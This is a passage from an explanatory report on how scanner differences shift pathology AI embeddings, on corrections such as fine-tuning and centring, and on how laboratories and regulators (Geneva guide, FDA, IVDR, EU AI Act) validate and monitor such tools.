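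On the Camelyon lymph node tiles, the researchers grouped Phikon-v2's embeddings by similarity and measured how well the groups matched hospital and tumour status, using the adjusted Rand index (about 0 for chance agreement, 1 for a perfect match). Fine-tuning reduced agreement with hospital from 0.46 to 0.01 and raised agreement with tumour status from 0.00 to 0.67. The fine-tuning data included none of these five hospitals, so the improvement carried over to unfamiliar ones.

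Average performance didn't fall, despite the risk that making an encoder ignore scanners would also make it ignore biology. The mean score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6, and the mean correlation with measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411. The 43% performance gain in the abstract is based on the models' ranks, not their accuracy. Some individual results got worse. For example, UNI2-h's AUROC for predicting HER2 status in one breast cancer dataset fell from 0.666 to 0.638.

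All four researchers work at the company Waiv, and their paper does not describe the fine-tuning method. Waiv has released two of the fine-tuned encoders, so others can test those but can't easily repeat the fine-tuning.

A lighter approach is to train a small addition to the encoder and keep its original weights frozen. A low-rank adapter does this by multiplying two narrow matrices and adding the product to one of the encoder's large ones. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 16,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, trained a variant of this adapter on strongly altered images. They found fewer signs of dataset-specific information in the features, but claim only that the features "may" be more robust.

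### Is the shift a constant offset?

If a scanner added the same vector δ to every embedding, subtracting δ would remove the shift without changing the encoder. The PLISM plots by Filiot and colleagues make such a constant offset plausible. Hou and Huang tested it more directly in their SCORPION measurements by estimating each scanner's average shift on some slides and subtracting it on others. This reduced the distance between paired embeddings by about 39% for one encoder and 21% for the other. If the shift were a constant offset, subtracting it should have removed almost all of the distance, except for scanning noise and small alignment errors.

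Part of the shift is therefore a constant offset, but much of the rest varies with the tissue. For a scanner left out of the training pairs, subtracting the other scanners' average shift removed only about 15% and 10%, so the offset also differs between scanners.

Filiot and colleagues argue that a full correction has to reach deep into the encoder. On the SCORPION matching test, fine-tuning raised H-Optimus-0's mean average precision from 0.91 to 0.99. The fine-tuned model also reached a given matching quality about eight layers earlier than the original, which suggests that fine-tuning changed more than the final embedding. This could help dictionaries trained on a middle layer, such as the one by Zafeiriou and colleagues.

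These results show that changing the encoder works well, but they don't show that it is necessary, because the researchers did not run mean-centring or CORAL on the same test. ScanGen improved agreement without changing the encoder. Hou and Huang used a linear map and a constant to remove 48% of the distance for one encoder, but only 18% for the other. A useful comparison would subtract each scanner's average paired shift from the original H-Optimus-0 embeddings and measure how much of the gap between 0.91 and 0.99 this closes.

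For now, subtracting an offset seems a reasonable first correction when a decision threshold has become too high or too low. It works less well for a named feature, because it may remove the average shift but leave a shift on particular tissue, such as cribriform glands.

### What a correction does to monitoring and explanations

Centring can also remove real differences between patients. In the two-number example, suppose hospital B has three tumour tiles for every benign one. Its average is (4.5, 4), so centring puts its benign tiles at (−1.5, 0) and its tumour tiles at (0.5, 0). Tumour tiles at hospital A are still at (1, 0). A feature that is active when the first number exceeds 0.75 would be active on half the tiles at A and none at B, although B has more tumour.

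Subtracting the scanner's effect as measured on paired rescans, (1, 3), would avoid this. An equivalent threshold would then give the true tumour prevalences, 50% at A and 75% at B. In the Korean study, the share of malignant slides ranged from 29% to 49% across hospitals, but Vanchhay and colleagues did not test whether centring had hidden any of that difference.

A hospital that recalculates its average every month would also hide drift from its own monitor, since the average of the corrected embeddings would always be zero. It should monitor the embeddings before correction, or track the averages it subtracts, because a sudden change in them is a sign of drift.

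Centring also causes a problem for an existing sparse autoencoder, because subtracting μ lowers the value of feature j before ReLU by w_j · μ. One solution is to add the baseline hospital's average after subtracting the new hospital's. This leaves the baseline hospital's embeddings unchanged, so the dictionary and thresholds still apply there. ScanGen keeps the original embeddings available for monitoring, but they are no longer the classifier's direct input. Explaining how the named features affect a prediction would therefore require tracing them through the added network.

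Fine-tuning the encoder changes the embeddings of old slides as well as new ones. If a hospital replaced Midnight-12k with its fine-tuned version, Mascaret, a feature called "cribriform" could become rarer on the same baseline slides. The old dictionary might also reconstruct the new embeddings poorly. The hospital would have to process its stored baseline images with the new encoder, train a new dictionary or adapt the old one, and set new activation thresholds and alarm limits. Pathologists would have to check the feature names on tiles from each site, and the developers would have to repeat the feature-removal tests. Colour calibration would require similar work because it changes the images that reach the encoder.

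A more robust encoder can also make a monitor less sensitive. If the encoder's embeddings barely respond to the scanner, the monitor may miss a gradual fault until the fault obscures the tissue. Missing a change is acceptable if the diagnostic model also ignores it, but the laboratory still needs separate checks of focus, colour and staining to find the fault early.

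## What do laboratories and regulators monitor today?

Accredited pathology laboratories already have procedures for changing a scanner or a stain, and some now apply them to AI tools. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* (Janowczyk, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) describes how this is done at Geneva University Hospitals, which scan more than 230,000 slides a year for diagnosis. Its main example is HPyloriDet, a tool that looks for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in antibody-stained biopsies and analyses about 100 slides a week.

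### When a change calls for new validation

To validate a tool, a laboratory shows that it meets targets set in advance, on the laboratory's own slides. After a change in equipment or preparation, the amount of retesting depends on the size of the change:

| Change | Response in the Geneva guide |
|---|---|
| New scanner model | Comprehensive revalidation |
| Replacement or upgrade within the same scanner model | Limited check of colour and of the tool's outputs |
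| Scanner software update | Repeat of the tool's quarterly check |
| New staining machine, protocol or reagent | Revalidation of the steps it affects, in proportion to the change |
| Adjustment of the algorithm | Possibly a new version, which needs revalidation |

The colour check compares scans of one reference slide by ΔE, a distance between colours on scales meant to match human vision. In its simplest form,

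ΔE = √(ΔL² + Δa² + Δb²),

where L is lightness, a runs from green to red, and b runs from blue to yellow. Differences of 2, 1 and 2 give a ΔE of 3. A scanner change can alter learned features while barely altering colour, so a small ΔE is not enough on its own. The guide also requires the tool's outputs to stay within set tolerances.

The paired rescans by Thiringer and colleagues support this distinction between a new scanner model and a replacement of the same model. Software updates are harder to classify, and some would warrant more than a brief check. Rotalinti and colleagues cite a breast-screening system whose recall rate tripled after a software update to the mammography equipment, although the AI model had not changed.

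Janowczyk and colleagues recommend processing a subset of slides on both the old and the new set-up. The laboratory then compares the tool's final outputs and, if they agree, moves the new set-up into routine use in stages. Features can change even when the outputs stay the same, so the laboratory could also compare each feature's activations on the paired scans, which would need no extra slides or diagnoses.

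### Quarterly checks and continuous checks

Once HPyloriDet was in use, the Geneva team began checking it quarterly on four representative slides per scanner model. Four slides can reveal a gross failure but would probably miss an occasional one. If a fault affected one slide in ten, four randomly chosen slides would have only a 34% chance of including an affected one.

Software therefore monitors the tool between these checks. It tracks image quality, the ratio of positive to negative slides, and the distribution of prediction scores for positive and negative slides separately. The guide suggests applying established control rules to these data, such as those of Westgard and Nelson. One of Nelson's rules triggers an alarm when nine readings in a row fall on the same side of the average.

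The share of positive slides varies a lot by chance. In a two-week survey, 33 of 172 slides (19%) were positive. At that rate, with 100 slides a week, the share would fall between about 11% and 27% in most weeks even if nothing had changed. The actual range would be wider because some slides come from the same patient.

Janowczyk and colleagues argue that a fixed algorithm should not drift on its own, so a laboratory should first look for a fault in staining, scanning or data handling and correct it there. This is sensible for a technical shift. But more infected patients would also raise the share of positive slides, and then there would be nothing to repair. (As with any drift alarm, accuracy may not have changed either.)

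The laboratory also takes part in an external scheme that compares its slides with those of other laboratories. The scheme's digital module covers only H&E, so it does not test the scans that HPyloriDet reads. The guide requires regular internal checks for an accredited tool with no external comparison.

### Validating the scanner and the AI separately

In 2026, the Digital Pathology Association recommended that laboratories validate scanners and AI algorithms separately. Allerton (2026) interviewed the recommendations' lead author, Nathan Silberman, in *Is Your Pathology AI Really Ready?*. Scanner validation covers colour, focus, resolution and compression, whereas AI validation compares the algorithm's answers with a clinical reference. Separate tests make it easier to find out whether the scanner or the algorithm is responsible for poor results.

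A scanner and an algorithm that each pass validation separately may not work together, because even a good scanner can move the algorithm's probabilities across its decision threshold. The recommendations address this through concordance studies, which test whether an algorithm gives the same answers on different scanners. Silberman prefers these studies to a full revalidation for every scanner, which he considers too expensive for an unclear gain in safety. The Geneva guide is stricter about new scanner models.

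The disagreement matters because concordance only loosely limits how much accuracy can fall. Suppose a yes-or-no algorithm is right on 95% of slides scanned on the old scanner and gives the same answer for 97% of them when they are rescanned on the new one. Its accuracy on the new scanner is then between 92% and 98%. If 20% of the slides contain cancer and all the changed answers are newly missed cancers, its sensitivity has fallen by 15 percentage points. A concordance study should therefore report changes in each direction separately and include enough slides with cancer.

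### Automated quality control on 94,995 images

Many laboratories still check image quality by eye. At the accredited institute described in *An equivalency and efficiency study for one year digital pathology*, the scanning team reviews about 10% of the digital slides. In one month, pathologists reported another 29 of 20,635 slides (0.14%) for low quality. *How Good is Quality Control in Digital Pathology?* (Wighton, 2025) reports on a survey of 19 European centres, fewer than half of which had defined quality-control processes for digital reporting and display.

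A large cancer centre has automated this work, according to a study in the *Journal of Pathology Informatics* summarised in ReachMD's *AI Quality Control Deployment Reshapes Whole-Slide Workflow* (2026). A commercial system, AIRAQc, checks each scan for missing tissue, folds, air bubbles, blur, knife lines, pen marks and dark spots. Preset thresholds determine whether the image is sent to the pathologist, for rescanning or for reprocessing. In one month, the system analysed 94,995 images at an average of 17 seconds each. All the reported clinical data came from one scanner model, the Leica Aperio GT450.

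Before this, the researchers ran the system on 4,250 slides from 690 cases without letting it affect routine work. It found quality problems in 9% of the cases, and human reviewers confirmed 91% of these. It also found significant defects on 8% of slides that the usual partial check by technicians would have missed. These figures are hard to reconcile. If the 8% refers to all the slides, about 340 had such defects, but the system flagged only about 62 cases, and cases averaged about six slides. Nearly every slide in the flagged cases would have had to be defective, unless those cases were unusually large or the percentages were calculated from different totals.

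Different standards probably explain much of the gap between 8% and the 0.14% that pathologists reported at the other institute. A pathologist can read around a blurred corner and has no reason to report it, but the blur may still affect a model that processes every tile.

ReachMD reports a mean artefact burden of 1.91% without defining it, but the figure is probably a share of the tissue or slide area. *GrandQC*, which describes another tool, reports that artefacts cover 2% to 10% of slide area in TCGA. The share of slides with any artefact can be much higher. *GrandQC adaptation as an artificial intelligence tool for quantitative artifact detection* found at least some artefact on 97.1% of 544 slides. Tile-level and slide-level prevalence differ in a similar way. An average can also hide how the damage is distributed, because 1.91% could mean slight damage on every slide or near-total damage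 on one slide in fifty.

### Artefacts and features as things to count

Tracking artefacts over time is nearly the same procedure as tracking a learned feature's prevalence. In both cases, the laboratory runs a fixed network on every slide, applies a fixed threshold, and compares the result with earlier periods. A laboratory that stores its blur measurements by scanner and week already has most of what it needs to monitor a feature.

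The main difference between monitoring artefacts and monitoring learned features is that a rise in artefacts is easier to interpret. People chose the artefact categories in advance, a technician can confirm blur by looking at the slide, and a rescan may fix it. If a learned feature for cribriform cancer becomes more common, the hospital may be seeing more of that cancer. If the feature has no name, staff may not know what to look for.

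Artefact counts also miss scanner shifts that leave the image looking clean. The artefact detector is a model, so its output may also depend on the scanner. In a test of 60 slides on three scanner platforms, AIRAQc's results agreed best for folds (over 97%) and air bubbles (over 98%).

Comparing feature counts from a sparse autoencoder with fold counts from an artefact detector can reveal a problem that neither would show alone. If the autoencoder's fold feature becomes more common but the detector finds no more folds than before, either the feature has begun to respond to something else or the detector is missing folds. A technician can tell which by looking at the tiles.

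The cancer centre followed AIRAQc for 20 weeks and over 600,000 slides, and found no evidence that its performance had drifted. This suggests that AIRAQc is stable on one scanner model, but does not show that it would detect the introduction of another. The study also didn't measure diagnostic accuracy or effects on patients.

### FAMOS, a monitor tested on chest X-rays

Luis and colleagues tested a broader system, FAMOS, that monitors images, AI outputs and the people who use them. It is federated, so each hospital processes its own data and shares only summaries. The study did not involve pathology. To simulate routine use, the researchers ran old chest X-rays (898 at one hospital trust and 564 at another) through two commercial AI products.

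On average, results appeared on the dashboard 20 seconds after an image entered the system. This is the processing time, not the time FAMOS would take to detect drift. Measuring that would require introducing a change at a known moment, such as images from another machine, and the researchers describe no such test.

For the images, FAMOS turned each X-ray into an embedding and reduced it to 27 numbers. It then calculated Hotelling's T², which measures how unusual an image is. When the numbers are uncorrelated and each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1,

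T² = z_1² + z_2² + … + z_27².

An average image scores about 27. The researchers set the limit at 53.3, and 78 of the 898 images exceeded it.

That number follows largely from how they chose the limit. They resampled the same 898 images 1,000 times, each time found the value that 10% of images exceeded, and set the limit near the top of those values. Slightly under 10% of the images were therefore bound to exceed the limit, whatever their quality, and 8.7% did. The more informative result is that 90% of the flagged images reportedly had real problems, such as poor positioning. The researchers don't give this percentage for the images below the limit, so it isn't clear how many problems the monitor missed.

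The monitor of AI outputs raised four signals. One product reported a type of lung opacity more often than expected and two findings in the aorta less often. The other reported masses in the centre of the chest more often than expected. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that some signals may be due to chance. Each of the 40 findings had one chart for increases and one for decreases, so the charts' 5% false-alarm rate would produce about four signals by chance alone.

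FAMOS also tracked whether people accepted the AI's answers. Four readers at each trust reviewed 180 X-rays each over ten sessions. Agreement was stable at one trust. At the other, it rose from about 70% to 83% over the ten sessions by the fitted model's estimate, though no individual reader's agreement crossed the alarm limit. Readers may have learned when the AI was reliable, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. Without correct diagnoses, the data fit both explanations. A pathology department that starts displaying named features could track agreement in the same way to see whether the names make pathologists more willing to accept the AI's answers.

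### What the law requires

Few AI products for whole-slide cancer images have reached the market. *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* (Matzko, Kucukgoz and colleagues, 2026) reports four with FDA authorisation and discusses at least nine with the European CE mark. Janowczyk and colleagues stress that, even after authorisation, each laboratory must verify a product on its own slides.

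In the United States, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without a new application. FDA guidance recommends that a plan describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, a plan might cover support for another scanner and specify the test slides and pass mark in advance. These plans are optional and concern changes to the product, so they don't by themselves require anyone to check for changes in a hospital's slides.

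The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices encourages manufacturers to monitor both performance and inputs after release. It is not legally binding, as Matzko and colleagues note. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and the FDA can require further surveillance of particular devices. But no general US rule requires every manufacturer to keep measuring an AI product's accuracy in routine use.

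European law is more demanding. Under Articles 78 to 81 of the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation, which covers pathology software, manufacturers must systematically collect and analyse data on a product's quality, performance and safety throughout its life. For software that diagnoses cancer, they must also update a safety report at least once a year. Article 83 requires them to report a significant increase in expected erroneous results. A manufacturer can notice such an increase only if hospitals compare the product's outputs with diagnoses and share the results.

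The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. As adopted in 2024, it classifies medical devices as high-risk if their approval requires an outside body. Article 72 requires the manufacturer to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. Article 26 requires the hospital to monitor the system according to its instructions and to ensure that the input data it controls suit the system's intended purpose. These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products and to 2 December 2027 for the other high-risk uses listed in the Act.

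### Does any rule cover features or explanations?

These laws and professional recommendations concern inputs, outputs, performance and safety. None expressly requires anyone to monitor how often a learned feature is active or whether its name is still accurate.

The AI Act may cover explanations indirectly. Under Article 72, manufacturers must collect data that let them assess whether a system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. One of these requirements, in Article 13, is that users can interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. If a product shows users a feature labelled "cribriform glands" and that feature starts responding to benign tissue in images from a new scanner, a regulator could argue that the product no longer meets this requirement. The Act doesn't describe such a case or prescribe a test for it.

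The Geneva team applied one possible practical test to HPyloriDet, a tool that shows pathologists the 20 regions most likely to contain Helicobacter pylori. Before approving the tool, the team required at least one of these regions to contain the bacterium on every positive slide, except slides with known problems such as blur. The tool met this target, although in one case a pathologist noted that a relevant region was missing from the 20. Pathologists can also mark a displayed region as wrong during routine work, and the team collects these corrections.

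This tests the evidence on the screen as well as the final answer, and a laboratory could test named features the same way. For example, it could require that pathologists confirm cribriform glands on at least 45 of 50 randomly chosen tiles with that label, and repeat the test whenever it changes its scanner. HPyloriDet's task is easier because a stained bacterium is usually either present or absent, whereas pathologists can disagree about whether a gland is cribriform. The laboratory would therefore first have to measure that disagreement on its old slides.
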